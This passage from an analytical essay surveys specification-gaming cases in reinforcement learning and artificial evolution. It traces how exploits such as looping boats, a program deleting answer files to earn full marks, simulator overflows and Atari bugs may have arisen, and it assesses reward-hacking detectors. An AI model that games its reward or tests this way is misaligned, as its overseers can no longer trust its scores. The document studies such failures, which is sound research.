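The paper gives no score or training history for the flip. In another of its experiments, an arm trained only to lift the brick learned to do so with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Random movement must therefore have lifted the brick now and then. Tipping a brick over is easier than lifting it, so the flip was probably close to the arm's ordinary behavior.

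Flipping the brick was also probably not the highest-scoring behavior. If the faulty version gave the same rewards, an arm that flipped the brick at once and collected 0.25 on every step would have scored at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 per attempt. Policies that reliably stacked the bricks averaged more than 100. Krakovna and colleagues open their discussion of specification gaming with this flip, so even a standard example may score lower on the proxy than the intended behavior would.

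Popov and colleagues describe another failure that may explain why training didn't move on to stacking. An arm that had learned to grasp did not go on to stack, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, leaving a lower-scoring stretch between the two behaviors. They filled this gap with a reward that rose smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached the other.

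In another experiment, attempts started at random points along the movements of an arm that could already stack. All ten training runs learned to stack within a million steps, using only the reward for a finished stack. That reward had not changed, but some attempts now began close enough to success for the arm to reach it by chance.

### Other exploits that random movement could begin

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to these choices, and the agent trained on that function while people continued to compare new clips. One robot trained to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

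The agent began by acting randomly, and random movement is more likely to produce the exploit than a real grasp. To look right through one camera, the gripper has to line up with the object only in the two dimensions of the image, but to touch the object it must also be at the right depth. If a random position has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough in each dimension, the gripper looks right once in 100 tries and touches the object once in 1,000. Because people chose the better of two clips, a slightly better alignment could win even when neither clip showed a grasp. Scores could therefore plausibly have risen steadily from random movement to the exploit, though OpenAI's post gives no scores from along the way. A real grasp would presumably have looked at least as convincing, so the exploit probably scored no higher than the intended behavior.

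Irpan collected similar stories from colleagues and warned that they were secondhand. In one, an agent was learning to navigate a room with many negative rewards and few positive ones within easy reach. Walking out of bounds ended the attempt without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave at once. An agent moving at random often leaves the room, which would put this exploit close to ordinary behavior. The exploit was also a local optimum, since reaching the positive rewards would have scored above zero.

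In another of the stories, a simulated hand was supposed to hammer in a nail and was rewarded for how far the nail went in, but it punched the nail with its own limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the hand, which then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. This is a small example of the pattern Yudkowsky expected, in which a patched objective still has an unintended solution. But the second solution was closer to hammering than the first, and neither was as far from the intended behavior as tiny molecular smiley faces.

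*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a case from hide-and-seek experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which teams of agents hid and searched among movable boxes and ramps. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. Hiders ordinarily run from seekers, so continuing past the edge seems like a small change. However, a hider's score also depends on the seekers, so the hiders' best behavior changes as the seekers learn. A behavior that earns nothing extra against clumsy seekers may increase the hiders' reward against skilled ones. Steps toward an exploit can therefore start to increase reward during training even though nobody has changed the rules.

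### Rewards that pay for going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Shaping means giving extra rewards for progress on a task that is too hard to learn from its final reward alone. According to Krakovna's list, the agent was rewarded for staying up and for getting closer to the goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in a physically stable loop.

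Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each meter the bicycle moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding in a circle of radius R brings the bicycle 2R meters closer on one half of the lap and takes it the same distance away on the other half. The agent therefore earns 2R for riding 2πR meters, or about 0.32 per meter, compared with 1 per meter for riding straight at the goal. If the goal is 1,000 meters away, the straight ride earns 1,000 in total, and circling passes that total after about 3,140 meters. Circling therefore earns more than the intended ride only if attempts last long enough, there is no large bonus for arriving, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards too heavily.

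Such an agent must first learn to stay upright, because a bicycle under random control soon falls over. Each additional second upright earns reward and gives the bicycle more time to make progress by accident. This suggests that the agent went from falling to balancing to circling, but the catalogue entry does not record this sequence.

Designers can add shaping rewards without making loops profitable. Let F(s) be a number for how promising situation s is, such as minus the distance to the goal, and let g be the discount factor. On each step, pay

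g × F(next situation) − F(current situation)

Discounting these payments in the usual way and adding them up over T steps gives

g^T × F(final situation) − F(first situation)

because everything in between cancels. Over a long run the first term shrinks to nothing, and every policy receives the same total no matter what route it takes. The shaping reward then cannot change which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards without this form can change it, and they give the CoastRunners boat as their example, since its targets reappear and every lap pays again.

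The boat is a better example of a high-scoring exploit than the brick or the bicycle because, by OpenAI's account, its circling outscored normal racing. Krakovna and colleagues go further, writing that the reward changed the optimal policy to going in circles. But a boat that circled without crashing or catching fire might have scored even higher, so the policy OpenAI observed may not have been optimal.

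We can't tell how training led the boat to circle in the lagoon. The first reward was easy to find, because the targets lie along the route and almost any boat that moves forward will hit one. Turning off into the lagoon may have brought less reward than hitting other targets until the boat learned to time its laps, or it may have brought more from the first visit.

Agents that loop don't always score highly. Pan and colleagues mention agents in three Atari games (Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist) that settled into suboptimal loops for a small repeated reward.

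### Why the half-cheetah stays on its back

Irpan gives no scores for the half-cheetah, but a robot that ran well would presumably travel faster, and so earn more reward, than one that slides along on its back. He guesses that each step the robot took from standing to lying on its back raised the reward. The reward would drop only afterward, as the robot moved from its back to its feet.

A series of worse policies between sliding and running can block training, but a bad moment within a good attempt need not. Suppose that the robot slides at 2 meters per second and could run at 6, that getting up takes 3 seconds without forward motion, and that an attempt lasts 20 seconds. Sliding the whole time earns 40. Getting up and running earns 17 × 6 = 102, so the lost seconds hardly matter to a robot that can do both. But a robot that has never learned to run earns at most 34 if it gets up, falls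 over and goes back to sliding. Because this is worse than average, the update makes getting up less probable.

Under the four labels, the robot's sliding is chained from the starting policy, if Irpan's guess is right, while running has become isolated from sliding. A policy could still learn to run from the original start in a different training run where the backflip never became entrenched. The barrier kept this robot from learning the behavior its designers wanted, and the same kind of barrier can keep training from reaching an extreme exploit.

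In another of Irpan's failed runs, a two-segment arm had to move its tip to a target and hold it there. The random initial parameters happened to produce almost full force in one direction or the other, so the arm spun very fast. Stopping it would have taken several exploratory moves in a row, and the policy never learned to do so. This was a failure to learn rather than an exploit, but it is the only case here where an account traces the final behavior directly to the starting policy.

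### A game model without fireballs

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a game in which monsters shoot fireballs. According to Krakovna's list, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs in some of its attempts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that made it disappear. These movements triggered errors in the network's imitation of how the monsters react.

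The agent is scored on how long it survives, so an attempt without fireballs leaves little to improve, and this exploit may have reached the maximum score in some attempts. It could still be close to the starting policy. If some ordinary movements happened to suppress one fireball, they would have prolonged survival, and training could have combined more of them. This is a guess, because the description does not include the agent's earlier behavior.

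The table compares these cases. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts discussed above. The first rewarded steps are inferences unless the table attributes them to someone.

| Case | Behavior early in training | First rewarded step | Lower-scoring stretch before the exploit | Final score | Would another behavior score higher? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick | – | Tipping the brick, likely by accident | Probably none | – | Yes, stacking | Probably near |
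| Gripper before the camera | Random movement | Lining up with the object in the image | Probably none | – | A real grasp probably ties | Probably near |
| Hide-and-seek runners | – | Getting away from a seeker | – | – | Depends on the seekers | Cannot be told |
| Circling bicycle | – | Staying upright longer | – | – | Depends on how long attempts last | Probably chained |
| CoastRunners boat | – | Hitting any target | – | 20 percent above human players | Not normal racing; perhaps cleaner circling | Cannot be told |
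| Half-cheetah on its back | Falling forward, in Irpan's guess | Falling forward, in Irpan's guess | None, in Irpan's guess | – | Yes, running, presumably | Chained, if the guess is right |
| Missing fireballs | – | A movement that suppressed one fireball | – | – | Perhaps not, in attempts without fireballs | Cannot be told |

These accounts don't show that any of the exploits was isolated, though those involving the boat, the hiders and the fireballs could have been. The labels "probably near" and "probably chained" are based on reasoning about random movement, and a log of the run would be better evidence.

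### Nine flawed rewards under controlled conditions

Pan and colleagues studied reward exploits systematically. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the agents on a true reward that was not used in training. The tasks were controlling a few cars among human-like drivers, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

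| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell as models grew? | Sharp shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Counts health costs too little | No | No |
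| Epidemic | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Counts smooth movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest exploit came from the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed. Smaller models merged their cars onto the highway from a ramp, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed higher. For example, if there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and merging slows everyone to 22 meters per second, the average speed is 22. If the ramp car stays stopped and the others drive at 25, the average is 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8, but the people in the stopped car never arrive.

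Other policies lost true reward through behavior that looks much less strange. In the epidemic task, larger models tightened restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They lost true reward because Pan and colleagues assumed that early restrictions are politically damaging. In the insulin task, larger models gave patients more insulin and lowered their health risk, but the treatment cost more. A public-health official could well recommend the first policy, and a doctor the second.

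In Riverraid with the penalty for shooting, larger models usually flew more skillfully and survived longer, which also improved the game score. But some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the beginning of the level while the game continues, so the plane survives without firing. Only some agents exploited this bug, even though they could reach it at the start of every attempt. The bug in Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, occurs in a treasure room at the end of a level.

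The experiments varied training time, action resolution and testing frequency as well as model size. On a Riverraid proxy that penalized jerky movement too little, more training first raised the true reward along with the proxy and then lowered it. In the traffic task, accelerations were rounded to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, and finer steps lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. More frequent testing for infection in the epidemic task had a similar, slight effect. Because the proxy reward hardly rose in these last two cases, they don't fit a simple picture in which agents do more harm by getting closer to the proxy's maximum. The agents apparently moved among behaviors with similar proxy rewards but different true rewards.

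### Whether a sudden shift means a jump in policy

Pan and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean a model size at which behavior changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. They found four, and caution that people who extrapolate from smaller models would have little warning of them.

The comparison is between finished policies, each trained separately from its own random start, so no agent had to switch from merging to stopping. A large model may have switched gradually during training, or it may never have merged at all. The sharp change across model sizes is compatible with either gradual or abrupt change within every training run.

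It is also weak evidence of which policies the smaller models could have represented. Even a tiny network can produce the constant output needed to always brake. If braking on the ramp was enough for the exploit, models of every size could represent it, and size affected whether training found it. An exact maximizer limited to the small networks would have found it.

A sharp change in outcome can also come from a modest change in policy, as with the walker and the cliff. Imagine a car that merges only when it sees a gap in traffic of at least G seconds. Say that gaps average 3 seconds, with short ones common and long ones increasingly rare (an exponential distribution), and that 20 gaps pass before the attempt ends. The chance that the car never merges is

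(1 − e^(−G/3))^20

This is 0.2 percent at G = 4, 24 percent at 8, 69 percent at 12, and 91 percent at 16. If training raised G smoothly because waiting a little longer kept the highway faster, an observer would still see the car switch from merging to staying parked permanently. A smooth process can also look sudden because rare behaviors grow slowly under policy gradients.

None of this shows that behavior changed gradually within the real transitions. Testing that would require following one large model through training and recording how often its cars stopped and its proxy reward at each point. Pan and colleagues compared an early copy of each policy, from the first one percent of training, with the copy that scored highest on the proxy, measuring the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 attempts. The correlation was lower in the trained policy but still positive in most cases,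 and it was negative only for the proxy that rewarded average speed at the merge. Because this comparison covers only two points in training, it can't show how the policies changed between them.

### Detecting an exploit by its distance

Pan and colleagues also tested whether exploiting policies lie unusually far from a policy that people trust. For each of five tasks, they chose a small or medium-sized model with a decent true reward as the trusted policy. They then ran each of the other policies and, at regular intervals, compared its probabilities for the next action with the trusted policy's in the same situation.

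One of their measures was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of action probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, even when one policy does something the other never would. The second measure, the Hellinger distance, has a similar upper limit. Each attempt was summarized by its mean distance or by its range, the gap between the largest and smallest distances.

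They had already sorted the policies into acceptable and problematic ones by true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. They scored each detector by the probability that it gives a random problematic policy a higher distance than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The detector based on mean Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 89 percent in a highway bottleneck, but only 53 percent in the merging task with the average-speed proxy and 45 percent in the epidemic task.

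These percentages come from few policies. In the bottleneck task, 9 problematic and 3 acceptable policies make 27 pairs, and the problematic policy was farther away in 24 of them. In the epidemic task, the problematic policy was farther away in 19 of 42 pairs.

The range of the Hellinger distance gave nearly the opposite result. It ranked 37 of the 42 epidemic pairs correctly and reached 71 percent on the average-speed proxy, but it fell to 57 percent when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. It probably did well in the epidemic task because the exploiting policies mostly agreed with the trusted one but departed from it sharply at a few moments, such as when they imposed early restrictions. Averaging over the attempt would hide those moments.

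Every tabulated detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. At least by these measures of action, then, an exploiting policy was often no farther from the trusted policy than an acceptable one was. The trusted policy also resembles an intended policy more than a starting one, so the test does not measure how far any agent moved during its own training.

### A study of gradual and sudden onset

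In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to classify how reward hacking appears over time. They tested five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and tasks built to invite hacking. They report that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, where an episode is one attempt at the task. Its onset was gradual in 67 percent of cases, sudden in 24 percent and intermittent in 9 percent. Sudden onsets were more common with A3C, an algorithm that explores aggressively (34 percent), and gradual ones with SAC, which they describe as making more conservative updates (78 percent).

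If these figures are sound, most exploits develop gradually, but their soundness depends on how the study identified exploits. Three experts labeled 2,156 episodes. The other 13,091 were counted as hacking when at least three of six automatic detectors flagged them. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular and treat the larger set as exploratory. On the expert-labeled episodes, 78 percent of the detectors' flags were correct.

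Most of the detectors flag statistical anomalies. One flags scores far outside the usual range, another flags action sequences that are unusually hard to predict from normal play, and a third flags a drop in the correlation between proxy and true reward. The expected correlation comes from early training, when the agent is still incompetent. A sudden gain in legitimate skill could produce both unusual scores and unusual actions. Only the detector for tampering with the reward computation checks for a specific mechanism, and that kind of hacking is rare.

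The episode counts also seem inconsistent. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random starts for each combination make 750 training runs. The 15,247 episodes therefore average about 20 per run, too few for anything to emerge at episode 200. Even if some algorithms did not run in every environment, the average would stay far below 200. The figures could be consistent if the study sampled episodes from longer runs, but each onset curve would then be based on a few scattered points.

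The timing of onset is also uncertain. Shihab and colleagues give a transition over 10 to 20 episodes as an example of sudden onset, but their detectors took an average of 12.3 episodes to detect hacking after it began. A delay that long can make it hard to tell an abrupt change from a short gradual one.

Better labels would still not show how far an exploit lies from ordinary behavior, because an onset curve shows how often the exploit occurs, not how the policy first came to produce it. The curve looks gradual when an agent finds an isolated exploit by luck and training then reinforces it slowly. It can also look sudden after a long chain of small rewarded changes, if the chain ends at a threshold, as with the car that waits for ever longer gaps.

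## Exploits found by artificial evolution

Unlike gradient training, artificial evolution changes candidates at random and then checks whether the change helped. A single lucky change can therefore produce a behavior far from the candidate's previous ones, so if isolated exploits are common anywhere, records of evolution experiments are a good place to look for them.

### How evolutionary search works

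Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, gives one of the most detailed accounts of a run. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the connections and functions of 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip. The program started with 50 random strings and repeated these steps:

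1. Load each string onto the chip and score the resulting circuit.
2. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
3. Choose parents for the other 49 places by rank, so that the best string can expect twice as many offspring as the median one (selection).
4. Usually, cut two parents at the same random point and join the first part of one to the second part of the other (recombination).
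5. Flip each bit of the offspring with a small probability, so that 2.7 bits change on average (mutation).

Artificial evolution doesn't need a differentiable score or a policy with smoothly adjustable parameters, so it can work on circuits, computer programs and the shapes of bodies. Policy-gradient methods can also use a score that isn't differentiable, but they do need a policy with smoothly adjustable parameters.

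Mutation can make helpful changes of any size, but large ones are rare. In Thompson's run, each bit flipped with a probability of 2.7 / 1,800 = 0.0015, so a specific bit flipped in about 1 offspring in 667, two specific bits together in 1 in 444,000, and three in 1 in 296 million. The run produced about 245,000 offspring over 5,000 generations. Even if every parent had been two specific flips away from an improvement, the chance of both ever occurring in the same offspring was 42 percent. If the improvement had needed three flips, the chance was about 1 in 1,200.

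Evolution can cross some wider gaps through neutral variants, which score the same as their parents. If the first of two flips is neutral, the string that carries it can survive and leave descendants, and the second flip can happen many generations later. In a population of 50 equally good strings, each has a 1-in-50 chance of becoming the ancestor of all later ones. Evolving software has plenty of neutral variants, because many random edits to a program leave it passing every test. A gradient method gets no signal from changes that leave the score the same.

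A slightly worse candidate can also last for a while. Under Thompson's selection rule, a string at the 40th percentile has 0.8 offspring on average, so its line shrinks by a fifth per generation. Before the line dies out, another mutation may more than make up for its lower fitness. Recombination can combine two changes that arose in different parents, provided that each survived on its own.

These features could let evolution find an isolated exploit that gradient training would miss. Gradient training also sometimes reaches distant behavior by chance, through random actions. But a mutated policy keeps its unusual behavior for a whole trial, which makes it easier to test a long, consistent departure from ordinary behavior.

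### Bodies that fall, flip and twitch

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved bodies made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that moved them. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over a ten-second lifetime. Lehman and colleagues recount that he hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel farther.

This score increases smoothly with height. If a rigid pole of height h topples with its foot in place, its center ends up h/2 to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is h/20. A 2-meter pole scores 0.1 meters per second and a 4-meter pole scores 0.2. Many random stacks of blocks presumably fell over in the first generation, and from there each increase in height raised the score. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

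Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but a few produced tall, motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures were long poles with a few large blocks on top. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head-first, which swung the foot high into the air and raised the score nearly tenfold. The patched objective had an exploit at least as extreme as the first, unlike in the case of the simulated hand, which came closer to hammering when it threw its hammer. A longer pole swings its foot higher, so evolution probably had a gradual path to this exploit too.

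Sims's swimming creatures exploited his physics simulator, which used the Euler method: at each time step, it moved every part as if its velocity and acceleration stayed constant until the next. The method adds energy to anything that swings back and forth. For a spring-like joint that oscillates at w radians per second, with time steps of length d, the energy grows at each step by a factor of

1 + (w × d)²

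With steps of 0.01 seconds, a joint that oscillates at 1 radian per second gains 0.01 percent more energy per step, and one that oscillates at 10 radians per second gains 1 percent. Creatures that twitched small body parts quickly gained enough free energy to shoot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Faster twitching gives more energy from the start, so this exploit also probably evolved through a series of rewarded changes, although the simulator's forces were more complicated than those of a single spring.

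Two other designs in Lehman and colleagues' collection look more like Yudkowsky's extreme optima. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. Nobody had limited the thickness, so the design fits Russell's observation about unconstrained aspects of a solution. In the other case, physicists wanted a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The anecdote doesn't show whether the search got there gradually or by a jump. If the energy model made close atoms repel each other and failed only at zero distance, the search would have had to jump over an energy barrier, for example through a mutation that gave one atom the coordinates of another. If the model had no such repulsion, the atoms could have drifted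 together gradually.

### Programs that broke their tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving variants of it and scoring each by how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

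This exploit was probably close to the original program, since a single edit that makes the program stop early or skip its output could be enough to produce it. Such an edit is much easier to make than a repair. A list with only one number would also pass the check.

In another experiment, programs were scored by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One program had deleted the files, which caused the test to give every program full marks. The other programs had inherited nothing from it, so someone looking only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that a solution had spread in a single generation. It is unclear from the account whether deletion took one edit or several, or whether deleting a single file would have earned partial credit.

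The tic-tac-toe player came from a 1997 university course in which students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student evolved a neural network whose output units used an exponential function to give the coordinates of its next move. It won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

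With the exponential encoding, a modest mutation could produce this exploit. An internal value of 3 gives a coordinate of e^3, or about 20, while a value of 10 gives about 22,000. A square board that wide has about 485 million squares. A move 1,000 squares away would only waste a turn, so the score may have dropped before it rose, but one change to the network's weights could have avoided the drop. The move also didn't need to be precise, since any square far enough away would crash the opponent. Early random networks may already have made such moves, but the anecdote includes no record of them.

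### A brake that overflowed

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Robert Feldt (1998) evolved programs to control a cable system that stops landing aircraft. Programs received graded penalties for letting the aircraft run too far and for excessive force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. A perfect program scored zero. A program that failed to stop the aircraft within 335 meters received a large basic penalty and a smaller one intended to separate programs that had almost succeeded from those that had hardly braked.

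In an experiment by Feldt, included in Lehman and colleagues' collection, programs got near-perfect scores almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

The overflow exploit would have been isolated from a program that already braked well, because reaching it gradually would have meant increasing the force through a range that wrecked the aircraft and brought heavy penalties. But evolution began with random programs, and a random formula can easily produce an enormous number. Feldt's published experiment used 1,000 programs per generation, so there were many chances for this to happen. The exploit's early appearance supports this explanation, though a count of overflows in the first generation would be much better evidence.

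The exploit also scored better than legitimate braking. Feldt reports 80 runs in which the best programs failed an average of 13 percent of 10,000 test landings, and the best of them failed 392. He warned that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because every evolved program depends on it.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

Thompson's tone circuit is among the strangest products of artificial evolution, and he recorded how it developed. It is not really an exploit, because it did what he wanted. The circuit used only 32 of the 100 available cells. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he fixed them at a constant value, probably because they affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

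No circuit in the initial population could do the task. The best one gave a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held a nearly steady high output for the low tone only. This neat behavior had disappeared by generation 1,400. The output was then mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that made no sense as digital logic. The circuit looked correct at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

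This progress was possible because Thompson scored circuits by the difference between their average output voltages for the two tones, which gave credit for even a slight difference. Earlier attempts, which were scored only on whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that passed its input straight through got zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits as a local optimum.

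These stages describe the best circuit in each generation, which may not be an ancestor of the final one. But the population had become genetically similar before scores began to rise, so successive best circuits were probably close relatives. Because the program always kept the best string, the best score could fall only through measurement noise. Together, these facts are strong evidence that a chain of small improvements led to a circuit no engineer would have designed.

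The circuit depended on its surroundings, and the score did not penalize this. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best string scored about 7 percent worse, although another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Someone who wanted a circuit that worked on any chip could reasonably call this dependence specification gaming.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a clearer exploit. Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target was 25 kilohertz. When he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, he found that random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to select. He therefore rewarded output of any kind:

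score = a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (target − |target − f|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude, *f* is the average frequency, *k* is a constant, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards steadiness. When *f* was 60 hertz or less, the score was just *a*.

Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna. These signals were steady enough to pass because the score covered only about 2 milliseconds.

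Each part of this exploit earned a reward. A circuit that amplified noise already earned the reward term a, and picking up a fairly steady signal then added the frequency term. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird as saying that "probably one sudden key mutation" enabled the circuit to pick up radio frequencies. Even if he was right, that mutation probably changed a circuit that selection had already favored for amplifying, so it would have been a rewarded step rather than a jump across lower-scoring behavior.

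The radio was probably not the highest-scoring circuit either. Its output was 10 to 50 millivolts and changed frequency rapidly, whereas the successful oscillators produced at least 100 millivolts and scored near the maximum on the frequency term. Rewarding amplitude helped half of the runs toward the intended behavior and led some circuits to a different behavior that probably scored lower.

### Two exploits in an Atari game

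In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy to train networks with 1.7 million parameters on eight Atari games. Two of the resulting behaviors in Q*bert became well known. In this game, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies chase them.

At each update, the program made 798 copies of the current policy, added random noise to each copy's parameters, and let each play the game once. It then moved the policy toward the 50 best copies:

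new parameters = old parameters + s × sum over the best 50 of (weight × noise)

where s is the size of the noise and the weights add up to 1. The weight of the copy ranked i is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i). An earlier method from OpenAI also scores noisy copies, but it uses all of them to estimate a gradient, with each copy's noise multiplied by its rank, and gives the result to a standard optimizer. Good copies pull the policy toward their noise, and bad ones push it away.

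The best copy gets about 8.2 percent of the total weight in the simple strategy, but only about 0.25 percent of the total absolute weight in the gradient estimate. Unlike Thompson's program, neither method adopts the best copy outright, so an exploit that only one of 798 copies finds can easily be lost at the next update. Both methods also use ranks instead of raw scores, so a copy that scores a million points influences the update no more than one that beats the runner-up by a single point.

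In the first exploit, the agent waits for an enemy to come close and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent loses a life but earns enough points for a new one, then repeats the cycle. Lehman and colleagues describe it as a bug in which the game doesn't count the lost life. A clumsy player often falls off the platform, sometimes with an enemy right behind, so the first reward was probably easy to find. Repeated jumping could earn more points only because the experimenters let play continue after a death.

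The second exploit begins when the agent completes the first level in a particular way. The game does not advance to the next level, and the platforms start to blink. Hopping around then earns the agent nearly a million points, compared with a previous record of around 24,000.

The table shows average scores over 30 evaluation games for three training runs with each method. The runs are ranked by score at each time, so a row may combine scores from different runs.

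| Rank among runs | Simple strategy, 1 hour | Simple strategy, 5 hours | Gradient estimate, 1 hour | Gradient estimate, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Lowest | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

Only one of the three longer runs with the simple strategy has an average score too high to reach without the blinking-platform bug. That policy triggered the bug in 8 of its 30 evaluation games, and scores of about 987,000 in those 8 games would account for the whole average. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained the simple strategy with five other numbers of parents, three runs each, but they don't say how many of those runs found either exploit. One success in three runs against none in three is too little to show that the simple strategy is better at finding such bugs.

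Completing the level earned points, so training rewarded the policy for getting close to the bug. Getting the order almost right presumably earned nothing extra, so training may well have found the exact order by luck. The bug also seems to require narrow conditions, since the policy missed it in most evaluation games, which differed only in having up to 30 idle moves at the start.

In Seaquest, the same search got stuck in a local optimum, even though evolution can make large jumps. Most runs settled on diving to the sea floor and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This scored much better than random play, and small changes apparently didn't improve it.

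### Which exploits look isolated

For evolution, the four labels are relative to the starting population. None of these accounts traces the ancestors of a candidate that used an exploit, so every "probably" below is an inference from how the score worked or when the exploit appeared.

| Exploit | First rewarded step | Worse or flat stretch before the exploit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Toppling over | Probably none | Probably chained |
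| Pole-vaulting creatures | Lifting the foot in a fall | Probably none | Probably chained |
| Twitching swimmers | Moving a part a little faster | Probably none | Probably chained |
| Radio instead of oscillator | Amplifying any signal | Probably none | Probably chained |
| Overflowing brake | Demanding enormous force | Only from careful braking | Probably near |
| Empty list | Returning too few numbers | Probably none | Probably near |
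| Baited enemy in Q*bert | Falling with an enemy close behind | Probably none | Probably near |
| Twenty-meter lens | – | – | Cannot be told |
| Carbon atoms at one point | – | Yes, if the model repelled close atoms | Cannot be told |
| Distant tic-tac-toe moves | Crashing one opponent | Perhaps wasted moves | Cannot be told |
| Deleted answer files | – | – | Cannot be told |
| Blinking platforms in Q*bert | Completing the level | Probably flat at the last step | Cannot be told |

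Four of the 12 exploits probably had rewarded intermediate steps, and three were probably within easy reach of the starting population. The published accounts don't give enough detail to judge the other five. None of the 12 has been shown to be isolated, although the blinking platforms are a good candidate.

The exploits with perfect or winning scores mostly came from software faults that many different behaviors could trigger. Any large enough force could overflow the brake calculation, any list with fewer than two numbers passed the sorting test, and any distant enough move crashed an opponent. The blinking platforms are the main exception, since they required a particular sequence. The designs with the most extreme shapes, such as the long poles, more likely evolved gradually as their scores kept rising.

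Researchers have rarely measured how much of a search space leads to an exploit, but Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici examined this question for a harmless, unexpected behavior. They evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light and expected a well-known design that steers with small corrections. Many robots instead spun their way to the light. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning occupied an extremely large part of the space of possible settings, while the expected design needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. A random search was therefore far more likely to start near settings that produced spinning.

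## How the true objective suffers as a policy moves away from its start

For most exploits in games, simulated bodies and evolved circuits, nobody measured how far the policy had moved by the time performance on the true objective fell. This is easier to measure in language models, because a model assigns a probability to every answer it can write. Researchers can estimate the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one, and plot performance on the true objective against it.

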